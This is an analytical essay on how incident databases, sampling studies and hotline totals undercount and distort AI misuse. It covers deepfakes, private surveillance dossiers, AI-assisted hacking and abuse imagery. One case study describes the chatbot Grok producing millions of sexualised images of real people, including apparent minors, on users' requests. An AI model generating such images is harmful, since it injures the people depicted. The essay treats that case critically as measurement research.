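Attribution means recognising that AI played a part. Readers of the Kenyan tweets did not recognise this because they had no reason to suspect a machine. AI's part in a bombing planned with a chatbot's advice also goes unrecognised unless somebody looks through the bomber's conversations with the chatbot.

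Someone also has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Viewers copy a popular video, so deleting the original doesn't remove it. A stalker who profiles his victim with an open-weight model on his own laptop can delete both the profile and the model in a minute. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a 2023 case in which AI-generated nudes of pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated in private group chats. The police had no images, which hampered their investigation, and the public knows about the case mainly because parents, pupils and staff talked about it.

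The fourth filter is disclosure. The record has to reach someone who is willing to report it. Any viewer of a political deepfake can call a journalist, and Begoña Gómez, as the person depicted, could go to court. The office that compiled the dossiers on religious figures did not want to disclose them, and its targets did not know about them, so only Anthropic was left to report the case. Governments can also block disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues mention terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security reasons, and a chatbot-assisted plot that the police break up early could easily be one of them.

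Capture is the step from a published report to a database entry. Richards and colleagues say that only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the press reach the AI Incident Database, and that almost all of those come from reports in English. A deepfake of a United States senator is therefore much more likely to be recorded than one of a mayor in rural Indonesia. If a police officer used an AI tool to track a former partner, the case might appear only in a local court judgment, which few contributors will read. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reliance on the media also leads databases to over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and users.

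Finally, the event has to fit the database's definition. Thousands of people may each lose a little time or money to AI-written spam without there being a distinct event for editors to file. If someone plans an attack with a chatbot and then drops the idea, nobody has been harmed, so editors have to decide whether the plan was a near harm. Under the OECD's definitions, the plan looks more like a hazard than an incident.

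Events don't always pass through the filters in this order. When an AI company searches its own logs, for example, it finds the misuse and the AI's part in it at the same time. But an event must still pass every filter to be counted.

### From filters to a count

Raw incident counts mix three quantities, as Mengesha and colleagues point out: how much opportunity there was for harm, how often harm followed, and how likely people were to notice and report it. Multiplied together, they give the number of entries to expect:

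*expected recorded count = exposure × harm per exposure × inclusion probability*

For voice-clone scams, exposure might be the number of calls scammers make with cloned voices, and harm per exposure might be the share of those calls that get money out of somebody. Multiplying the two gives the true number of successful scams. The inclusion probability is the product of the chances of passing each of the six filters, where each chance applies only to events that passed the earlier filters.

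An invented example shows how quickly an event's chance of being recorded shrinks when the chances of passing each filter are multiplied. Suppose a broadcast misuse and a private misuse each occur 10,000 times a year, and every event that reaches the sixth filter fits the database's scope.

| Filter | Broadcast: chance of passing | Broadcast: events left | Private: chance of passing | Private: events left |
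|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 7,200 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 6,480 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 3,240 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Capture | 0.2 | 648 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 648 | 1 | 3 |

None of these chances is implausible. The broadcast misuse is at most nine times as likely as the private one to pass any single filter, and the two are equally likely to pass the capture filter. Yet the broadcast misuse ends up with 216 times as many entries.

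If private misuse doubles to 20,000 events while everything else stays the same, the true total rises by 50%, from 20,000 to 30,000, but the record rises by only about 0.5%, from 651 entries to 654. That increase would go unnoticed because chance alone would typically move a count of this size by about 25 in either direction.

### How the counts mislead

In the example, half of the misuse in the first year is private, but private misuse makes up less than 0.5% of the entries. An official who divided a budget in proportion to the entries would spend nearly all of it on broadcast misuse. Comparisons between kinds of misuse, companies or countries are safe only if incidents in each group have about the same inclusion probability. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and warned that the concentration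 might reflect the interests of a small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports.

Missed growth is harder to demonstrate with real figures, because that takes a second, more complete count. Self-driving cars have one, since American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found four matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and four for 2025. Over the same two years, the crash reports filed with the federal road safety agency rose from 526 to 975. Taking both series at face value, the chance that a crash would get an entry fell by almost half, from about 0.8% to 0.4%. Four entries are too few to put much weight on that figure, and a single entry can cover several crashes. Still, anyone with only the database would have concluded that nothing had changed. Crashes are not misuse, but they are much easier to see than dossiers.

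A change in attention alone can cause the opposite error, false growth. In the invented example, suppose the amount of misuse stays the same but contributors become keener, and the chance of capture rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The number of recorded events then rises by 50%.

The AI Incident Database shows a milder version of this. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 new entries for May to July 2026, over a third more than in either of the previous two quarters. Atherton's February roundup had counted 108 for the three months to January, and the entry numbers imply 109 for the three months in between. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed manipulated media around an election and then searched back through the local press. Those 15 account for more than a third of the increase in entries, and some of the events dated from 2025. Atherton warns readers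 not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was still worth making, since it preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored.

Publicity about incidents can also generate more publicity. The February roundup carried the statement that deepfake-enabled fraud "is now a default business model". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four days later a Guardian headline attributed the finding to a "study". The source was an informal blog post. Such headlines probably encourage more people to look for deepfake fraud and report it. The OECD has observed in its own incident monitor that incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but their share of all AI news has fallen. Neither trend shows whether harm is rising, and the share may have fallen only because coverage of AI as a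 whole grew faster than coverage of its harms.

Private misuse also tends to enter the record after a disaster, which biases the record towards severe cases. Five consecutive entries in Atherton's list for May to July, numbers 1487 to 1491, concern people who reportedly or allegedly used ChatGPT around the time of an attack or a killing. They include a mass shooting at Florida State University, a stabbing at a school in Finland and an attempt to stab an officer at an Israeli police station. All five entries were added after the violence, one of them more than fourteen months later. The list has no matching run of entries for people who asked similar questions and then did nothing.

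Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a chatbot for help with an attack and 20 of them carry one out. If an attacker's conversation has a 50% chance of becoming public and anyone else's has a 0.01% chance, the record will contain about eleven cases, ten of which ended in violence. A reader would conclude that nearly everyone who asks such questions goes on to attack, when the true figure is 0.2%. If better policing stopped half of the attacks, the record of attack planning would shrink by almost half, even though just as many people were planning attacks. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* found a similar slant in incidents involving children, where the public repositories favour events that are acute, legally visible and socially alarming.

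### Whether trends are safer than levels

A common reply is that an inaccurate count may still show the right trend. A bathroom scale that always reads two-thirds of the true weight still shows whether someone is gaining weight. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they classify harms by their trends rather than their totals. They argue that if people's tendency to report stays roughly stable, much of the uncertainty about levels cancels out.

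The algebra supports them. Dividing one year's expected count by the previous year's gives:

*growth in the record = growth in true events × change in inclusion probability*

Each term is the ratio of the later year to the earlier one. If the inclusion probability is the same in both years, the last term is 1 and the record grows as fast as the misuse does, however small that probability is. Otherwise, the recorded trend is off by a factor equal to the last term. Small changes also multiply across the filters. In the invented example, raising each of the first five chances for broadcast misuse by a tenth would increase its entries by 61% with no additional events.

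Even when the probability of being recorded is constant, a trend based on few entries is unreliable. In the example, the expected number of entries for private misuse correctly doubles from three to six. But if events enter the record independently, there is still about a 15% chance of finding three entries or fewer in the second year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the cancelling weakens as counts drop, and that it can't help with harms that never enter the database.

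Pooling different kinds of misuse can also make counts misleading. When the private misuse doubled, the combined record missed nearly all of the growth, even though the chances of passing each filter had not changed. A larger share of the events now belonged to the kind that is seldom recorded, so the average inclusion probability across both kinds fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. For a count to track growth, this probability has to stay constant for the group being counted, which makes "AI misuse" as a whole a poor group to count.

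California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its public roads to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database month by month from January 2019 to February 2025 to test whether the two showed the same trends. The correlation was 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Allowing for late press reports raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

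They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once from the database and once from the official reports. The two sets of labels matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They also found five sudden shifts in the official series, only two of which appeared in the database. The three missing from the database probably include changes to testing during the pandemic and the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

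This is strong evidence against reading monthly trends from press-based counts, though the comparison is somewhat unfair. The official reports include collisions too minor for newspapers to cover, and the database has no self-driving incidents in more than half of the months, so a weak correlation is not very surprising. Yearly totals might agree better. But entries for private misuse are likely to be even sparser, and there is no compulsory count to check them against.

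A change in how people label cases is one warning sign that an inclusion probability is likely to shift. The FBI's annual report on internet crime had a section on AI for the first time in its 2025 edition. Mengesha and colleagues report that this edition linked about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints to AI. That number may well rise in future editions as victims learn to mention AI and staff learn to look for it, even if scammers use AI no more than before.

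The organisations that supply the records can also change. Mengesha and colleagues looked at the breach reports that the telecoms company Verizon compiles each year from police, insurers, forensic firms and others. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches in the financial sector as a whole rose by about 40%. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise and a change in contributors, and declined to classify the trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms.

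Public interest in AI can make an incident more or less likely to be recorded. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, but that journalists lose interest once incidents become routine. They suspect the second effect is much larger. They also compared an index of incidents, built from press reports, lawsuits and AI companies' figures, with an index of AI use, and found that incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. They cautiously interpret this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable. But if an incident in 2025 was only a fifth as likely to enter the index as one in 2023, that alone would produce a decline of about that size.

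Company figures in the same index, such as account bans and reports of illegal content, go up when a company invests in finding violations, as Trout and colleagues say, so better enforcement can look like more misuse. But if people who compile dossiers move from hosted services to open-weight models on their own machines, companies will find fewer of them, and the misuse will seem to decline even though it has become harder to stop.

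Reporting delay distorts the most recent part of any series. Abraham and colleagues found that half of the deepfake incidents after 2021 were reported within a day. Most of the chatbot conversations in Atherton's list took about a year or longer to appear, because they emerged only after an attack, an investigation and often a court case. A chart drawn today would therefore be nearly up to date on deepfakes but missing most of the latest year of attack planning.

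These shifts can distort some counts more than others, because a probability can't rise above 1. In the invented example, 6.48% of broadcast events enter the record, so better reporting could multiply the entries by 15 at most. Only 0.03% of private events get in, so their entries could rise more than 3,000-fold with no change in the misuse itself. One AI company's decision to publish its case files could suddenly produce a large part of that increase. To check any reported increase, readers can ask how far the inclusion probability would have to move to explain it. If fact-checkers already catch and list most of the political deepfakes in a country, and their list triples, most of the increase has to be real. But if the known cases of AI-written surveillance dossiers go from two to six, the number of dossiers may not have changed at all.

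## Incident databases built from news reports

Many published statistics on AI misuse come from a few catalogues of news stories. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database by hand, while the OECD uses language models to sort the news for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The two methods produce different mistakes, but both miss incidents that news outlets don't report.

### The AI Incident Database

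Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. The submitter pastes in the text, gives its source and date, and either attaches it to an existing incident or proposes a new one. An editor then applies Atherton and McGregor's test, which requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, some harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the account. If the event passes, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters and tags the people and companies involved.

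One incident can have many reports. If a second newspaper covers the event, or a victim sues a year later, editors add the new article to the existing entry. A coordinated campaign can also count as one incident, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create an entry for every post or target. An intelligence office that writes dossiers on dozens of people might get one entry, while three unrelated pranksters who each post a harmful deepfake would get three entries.

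Some of the rules make private misuse harder to record. Editors don't create incidents from aggregate claims that they can't break down into identifiable events. Much of what outsiders learn about private misuse comes from such claims, like a company's statement that it banned several hundred accounts. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. Deepfakes easily pass this test, but an editor could reasonably hesitate over an AI-written dossier on a dissident, because security offices kept such files long before language models existed. This is true even though Atherton and McGregor name surveillance as a malicious use that can qualify.

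The database has grown quickly. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed a dataset of just over 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. According to Atherton, incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reported incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October.

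It is hard to say how much of this growth reflects more harm, because the effort to collect reports also varies. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the database's lower intake of reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. Growth measured from 2022 therefore probably starts from too low a base.

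Extra searching can also add older incidents, as the search of Kosovo's press did. The AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for February to April lists four entries, 1456 to 1459, about purportedly AI-generated or manipulated videos of Croatian public figures. One of the videos dates from 2023 and the others from August to October 2024. A similar search may explain why they entered the database only in 2026. Such searches can find only what the press covered, so they would miss a dossier that never came to a newspaper's attention. Atherton and McGregor likewise tell researchers that harms inside private organisations may be underrepresented, and that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector has no incidents.

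### The OECD monitor

The OECD collects its entries automatically, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor draws on Event Registry, a news-tracking platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event into clusters. Each day, the monitor retrieves about 1,000 clusters tagged with an AI-related concept, such as generative AI or facial recognition. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.

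The models then classify each article in a cluster, and if most of the articles get a different label, the cluster takes that label. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three of the articles. It also checks whether any of the ten most similar entries already in the monitor describes the same event.

Even a small error rate matters because so few clusters qualify. Suppose that 10 of a day's 1,000 clusters are real incidents or hazards and the models find all of them. If they also wrongly accept one in 200 of the other 990, they add about five false entries, and a third of the day's entries are wrong. Missed incidents are harder to notice. A long article about police spying that mentions the software only in passing may not receive an AI tag, and so never reach the language models.

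The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be misclassified as a separate event, although the comparison with existing entries should catch some repeats. This inflates the count for misuses that stay in the news. A deepfake of a politician may make headlines when it appears, when she sues and when a court rules, and each round of coverage could produce a new entry in the monitor, whereas the AI Incident Database would have a single entry for all three.

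An entry may also keep describing a video as AI-generated after investigators have shown that it was real, because the o3-mini model writes the summary when the entry first goes up. Atherton and McGregor, by contrast, tell their editors to revise or even remove such an entry.

In November 2026 the OECD monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, nearly twelve times the number of entries in the AI Incident Database that summer. The hazards have not harmed anyone yet, and an unknown number of the entries are repeats. The OECD's methodology gives two figures for new entries, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. At 30 a day, the monitor would have gained about 22,000 entries since the current method began in November 2024, more than it contains, so the average has presumably been lower.

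The OECD plans to add open submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which could bring in some private misuse that the press has not covered.

A third catalogue, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), relies on manual review, as the AI Incident Database does. Li and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. If a security office quietly adds names to a file for five years, that doesn't meet the definition because it is neither sudden nor public.

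### The Google DeepMind study

Marchal and colleagues at Google used news reports to count the types of generative AI misuse between January 2023 and March 2024. The AI systems of that period were far weaker than today's, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they still illustrate well what a careful search of the news can and cannot find.

The researchers began with a proprietary "social listening" tool, which scans social media, blogs and news sites for mentions of a subject. They also searched news sites and blogs manually, pairing terms for generative AI, such as "deepfake", "GPT" and "Midjourney", with terms for misuse, such as "victim", "fake" and "malicious". After removing duplicates and irrelevant stories, they had 191 cases. For each case, they recorded the tactics (what the user did with the AI) and, where possible, the main goal.

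| Goal | Tactics counted | Share of all tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 26.5% |
| Monetisation and profit | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
| Reach (spreading a message or brand) | 9 | 3.6% |
| Unclear | 6 | 2.4% |
| Terrorism and extremism | 4 | 1.6% |
| Parody | 4 | 1.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% |
| Child abuse | 3 | 1.2% |
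| Hate, subversion and civil unrest | 5 | 2.0% |

Marchal and colleagues describe opinion manipulation as 27% of all reported cases, but their table counts 249 tactics, and a case can involve more than one. The three tactics counted under cyberattacks may come from only two cases. The "Research" category mostly consists of people testing AI systems for weaknesses, which isn't misuse as defined here. Excluding it would raise opinion manipulation's share to 31% and cyberattacks' to 1.4%.

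The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, with 55 counts. Mass-producing or amplifying content had 34, running fake personas 31, and fabricating evidence or events 29. Nearly all of these work only if someone sees or hears the result. Tailoring output to particular targets, perhaps the tactic closest to compiling a dossier, had five.

Marchal and colleagues define sixteen goals in an appendix, but their count has no column for two of them, surveillance and market manipulation. Presumably they had few or no cases of either.

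The search terms may explain part of the gap. They include "deepfake", which names a product that people usually see, but no equivalent for private misuse, such as "surveillance", "spy" or "stalk". However, they also include words as broad as "use" and "data", so an article about spies using GPT-4 would have matched. The bigger obstacle is that a journalist or blogger had to know about the spies to write that article.

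The study's restriction to generative AI excluded much more, including misuse of facial recognition, predictive policing and automatic licence-plate readers, which a police officer can use to follow a former partner. These systems don't generate text or pictures, so their misuse was outside the study's scope even if the press had covered it thoroughly.

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert operations may be underreported, and that companies may keep what they know about them private. Their example is the use of AI to disguise malicious code. They still conclude that most misuse of generative AI exploits easily accessible capabilities and takes minimal technical expertise. Their data support this for reported misuse but not for misuse in general, because skilled attackers are better at staying out of the news.

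### Later studies

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Some shares are growing, some are shrinking, and others rise and fall. Because the shares add up to 100%, a burst of stories about deepfakes would reduce the share of every other theme, even if journalists wrote as much about those themes as before. A theme's share may therefore fall while the number of stories about it grows.

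Li and colleagues used the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for their study of 499 generative AI incidents. They left out the OECD monitor because software curates it and because its definition of an incident is broader. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, or about 40%, more than any other cause they identified. They contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which most of the harm was not malicious.

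In Li and colleagues' data, malicious use was the leading cause of incidents involving images, video or audio, but not of those involving text, where false statements invented by the AI were prominent. This could be because people rarely recognise AI-written text when someone misuses it, whereas a judge can discover that an invented precedent doesn't exist. But the same pattern would appear if people misused image and voice tools more often than text tools. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfake impersonations are overreported because they are sensational and easy to understand, and that unsanctioned use of AI at work and in universities is common but seldom reported because people conceal it.

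*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* relies heavily on the OECD monitor, which supplied 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents involving children. AIAAIC supplied 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The researchers excluded duplicates and coded every incident by hand, which should have removed some of the monitor's errors, but they could not add stories that its software had missed. Sexualisation was the most common harm to individual children, with 316 incidents. Sexual exploitation accounted for another 131, and addiction or compulsive use for 79. The researchers warn against concluding that sexualisation outweighs harms such as dependency.

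The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk. It places 329 of 426 misuse incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The tracker's categories don't show how often surveillance appears, because the MIT taxonomy combines it with disinformation and influence at scale in a single subdomain. That subdomain can include both a fake video seen by millions and a secret file read by one person. The published figures give only an upper limit of 97 surveillance incidents, which is the number of misuse incidents outside the fraud category. Those 97 also include disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons.

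The fraud category also mixes audiences of different sizes. It can include both an advert seen by thousands of people, in which a cloned celebrity promotes a fake investment, and a phone call to a single pensioner. To compare broadcast, targeted and private misuse, researchers would have to re-sort the individual entries by who received the AI-generated material.

### A ledger of AI-assisted hacking

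A search for one kind of misuse can find far more cases of it than a general search. *AI Hacking Incidents* is a public ledger of cyberattacks in which, according to published reports, the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. Its compilers caution that these counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up rather than what happened.

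The ledger lists only one independent publisher for 201 attacks, about 70% of its entries. It lists two or more for 57, and the remaining 31 are known only through an incident database. If the only publisher of an attack had kept quiet, as a security firm might to protect a client, the attack would probably be missing from the ledger. The Spanish campaign video, by contrast, would have become known even if most newspapers had ignored it.

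The compilers also grade the evidence that the attackers used AI. They rate 146 attacks as confirmed, which means that an AI company, a victim, a government or the main investigator has said that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as company records or recovered prompts. For another 110, the evidence is strong but indirect: a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from what the attackers left behind, such as code or comments that a language model appears to have written. The compilers class the last 33 as suspected. Attackers who tidied up their code before using it would leave less indirect evidence, so the ledger probably over-represents careless attackers.

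The ledger also provides a rough check on the Google DeepMind study, since it covers the same period. It has eleven entries from January 2023 to early March 2024. Six involve faked voices or faces, and Marchal and colleagues would probably have counted most of these as fraud. The other five entries, all dated February 2024, involve hacking groups that used ChatGPT. Such cases usually become public through AI companies' threat reports.

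Marchal and colleagues counted only three cyberattack tactics in the whole period, but they may have counted the five groups as one case if they read about them in a single article. Adding all five would still leave cyberattacks far behind opinion manipulation. This is some evidence that the general search did not miss many published attacks. The ledger also relies on published reports, so it can't show how many attacks both sources missed.

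### Whether visible misuses are simply commoner

News reports may well contain more deepfakes than dossiers because people make more deepfakes. Marchal and colleagues point out that pictures and recordings of people are easy to find online, and that the misuses they found took little skill. A teenager with a phone can fake a nude photo of a classmate, while relatively few people have reason to compile a dossier. If this explanation is right, the databases miss many cases of every kind but still put the kinds in roughly the right order of frequency.

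Marchal and colleagues also mention the other explanation, that misuses involving human likeness may attract more media attention. News data alone can't show which explanation is right, because a raw count reflects reporting as well as frequency, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. In the Google DeepMind study, opinion manipulation had 22 times as many entries as cyberattacks. That ratio would arise if opinion manipulation were 22 times as common and both were equally likely to be reported. It would also arise if cyberattacks were ten times as common but 220 times less likely to be reported. A reporting gap that large could be real, since the six filters in the earlier invented example produced a 216-fold gap and each step was plausible.

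The figures are even less informative about surveillance, for which the study apparently found no cases. If cases enter the news independently and a search would find three on average, there is a 5% chance that it finds none. A count of zero therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only expected counts above three. If one case in a hundred reached the news, up to about 300 cases could have occurred. With the 0.03% chance from the invented example, the limit would be about 10,000. So surveillance with generative AI may have been very rare in 2023, or more common than everything else in the dataset.

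Deepfakes feature prominently in the AI Incident Database, in the study of incidents involving children and in the Google DeepMind data. All three draw largely on the press, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that deepfakes are as prominent among all misuses. More news databases would not help much, because reading another 100,000 articles would give a more precise count of recorded cases but wouldn't show what share of all cases gets recorded.

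How common a misuse is also depends on what one counts. An office with a single account can profile dozens of people over several months, and a database may record that as one incident. Visible misuses could therefore be more common than hidden ones by number of perpetrators but less common by number of people targeted. Someone deciding how much to spend on protecting dissidents would need to know how many people are under surveillance, which a count of offices doesn't show.

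The view that visible misuses are more common is probably partly right, since surely more people want to humiliate a classmate than work as intelligence officers. But a jealous partner or a vindictive employer can also ask a chatbot to build a profile of someone, and such private misuses are among the least likely to reach a newspaper. To separate how common a misuse is from how visible it is, researchers need a source that detects public and private misuse in the same way. For commercial chatbots, the companies' own logs come closest, because requests for a dossier and for a fake news article both leave a conversation on the company's servers.

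## Counts of published deepfakes, abuse imagery and spam

Researchers can collect posts, files or emails themselves and work out what share of them AI produced, without waiting for a journalist to notice a misuse. This method can find millions of cases where a news database has a single entry. But it works only for material that somebody can collect, and sampling, hotline reports and text detectors each introduce their own errors.

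### Sampling Grok's public images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis. They tagged Grok's account under somebody's post, and the account published the edited picture in the same thread, so outsiders could count the results.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find those containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised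 images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis labelled 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000.

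The larger estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 images, so its sampling error is small, with a 95% margin of about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so its 95% interval is proportionally much wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of what to count matters more. CCDH included men, women and children, and classed a picture as sexual if the person wore underwear or swimwear. Conger and colleagues counted only women and chose a conservative figure. Neither group could tell from a picture alone whether the person shown had agreed to it.

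*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) shows how much a count of children can change with the definition. Bouchaud, who works for the non-profit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and used Google's Gemini model to label them. The model labelled 2% as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire. At that rate, 30 in 20,000, CCDH's 4.6 million images would include about 7,000, not 23,000. The two periods overlap by only four days and the practice was escalating, so both figures may be right for their dates. But 23,000 is an estimate that could be too high, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents it as a minimum, saying that Grok generated "at least" that many images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's definition was also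 broader than that phrase suggests, since it included swimwear.

People who counted only what they saw reported much smaller numbers. According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks spotted roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, and another researcher catalogued almost 500 cases. The estimate by Conger and colleagues averages about 139 a minute over nine days. Some of the difference reflects growth after 31 December, the first day of the surge, but the early observers also had no total to scale their counts up to.

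Sampling depends on access, which a platform can refuse. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such pictures by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. Musk also sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January. Researchers therefore tend to study open places. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a public board on the forum 4chan where people request fake nudes of real individuals, chosen partly because its size and accessibility made it measurable. The study used one detector for fully synthetic pictures and another for photos in which AI had altered only parts of the body. A closed chat group that trades the same kind of pictures would be much harder to study this way.

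### The same practice in private apps

Grok also has its own app and website. Pictures that users make there stay private unless they share a link, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Just before Christmas, X introduced an "Edit Image" button that sent users from a public photo to the Grok website, where they could download the edited picture without posting it.

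The Commissioner asked X and xAI for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes. X replied that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI held the records of the private pictures from the separate app and website, but said it had no reliable method of producing a breakdown for them.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and finds Grok's private service far more explicit than its account on X. But outsiders can normally open such a conversation only if someone has shared its link, and people who share links may not be typical. There is also no total number of conversations from which to estimate how many were explicit. The sample therefore shows that people used Grok privately for sexual content, but not how common this was.

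It is hard to tell from public posts whether the restrictions on Grok worked. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January. Conger and colleagues noted that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. If users moved there, a count of public posts would fall steeply even though the same people kept generating it. There is some evidence of a real reduction. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, researchers told WIRED that new filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people. Measuring that reduction would require counts of privately generated images from before and after the restrictions.

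The public half of the episode now dominates other statistics too. Resemble AI attributed 87% of the AI-generated files connected with deepfake attacks to Grok in its news-based tally for the first half of 2026, which Tom's Guide covered in *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*.

### What a hotline's total measures

Researchers can't lawfully build their own collections of child abuse imagery, so the counts come from hotlines. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assess material that the public reports or that they find themselves. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, they identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The IWF cautions that this total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public sends in.

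Wider searching probably can't explain most of the rise in videos. Reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery rose from 193 to 491, so even if wider searching caused that entire increase, it would account for a factor of 2.5 and leave a hundredfold rise in videos unexplained. This calculation is rough because a single report can lead to many files. The average in 2025 was 16 files per report, and one large collection could add hundreds of videos.

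Still images provide a better check, because if analysts had simply searched harder, they should have found more stills too. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, puts the increase in AI-generated images and videos combined at only 14%. The number of stills must therefore have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. This fits the analysts' belief that offenders switched from stills to video as open-source video models spread in 2025. It would also fit a decision to watch more sites that specialise in video, so search effort may still account for part of the rise in videos.

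AI-generated abuse videos almost certainly became far more common, but the multiplier of 265 means little, because finding one more page with 13 videos in 2024 would have halved it. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* gives a steadier measure of scale, reporting that AI produced about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos that analysts assessed in 2025. That share may be too low, since the IWF says that many AI-generated images look indistinguishable from photographs, and analysts may have mistaken some for real ones. It also excludes files that never leave the maker's computer.

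### A million reports from Amazon

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the American hotline to which technology companies must report suspected abuse material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports.

Those reports came from Amazon's scans of public web data before it trained its AI models on that data, not from people using AI to make abuse images. Amazon had automatically reported anything that seemed to match a known abuse image. Amazon (2026) later told Senator Charles Grassley that human reviewers had checked the 1,098,047 detections and found that 99.6% were false positives. It withdrew 1,093,671 reports and confirmed 4,376.

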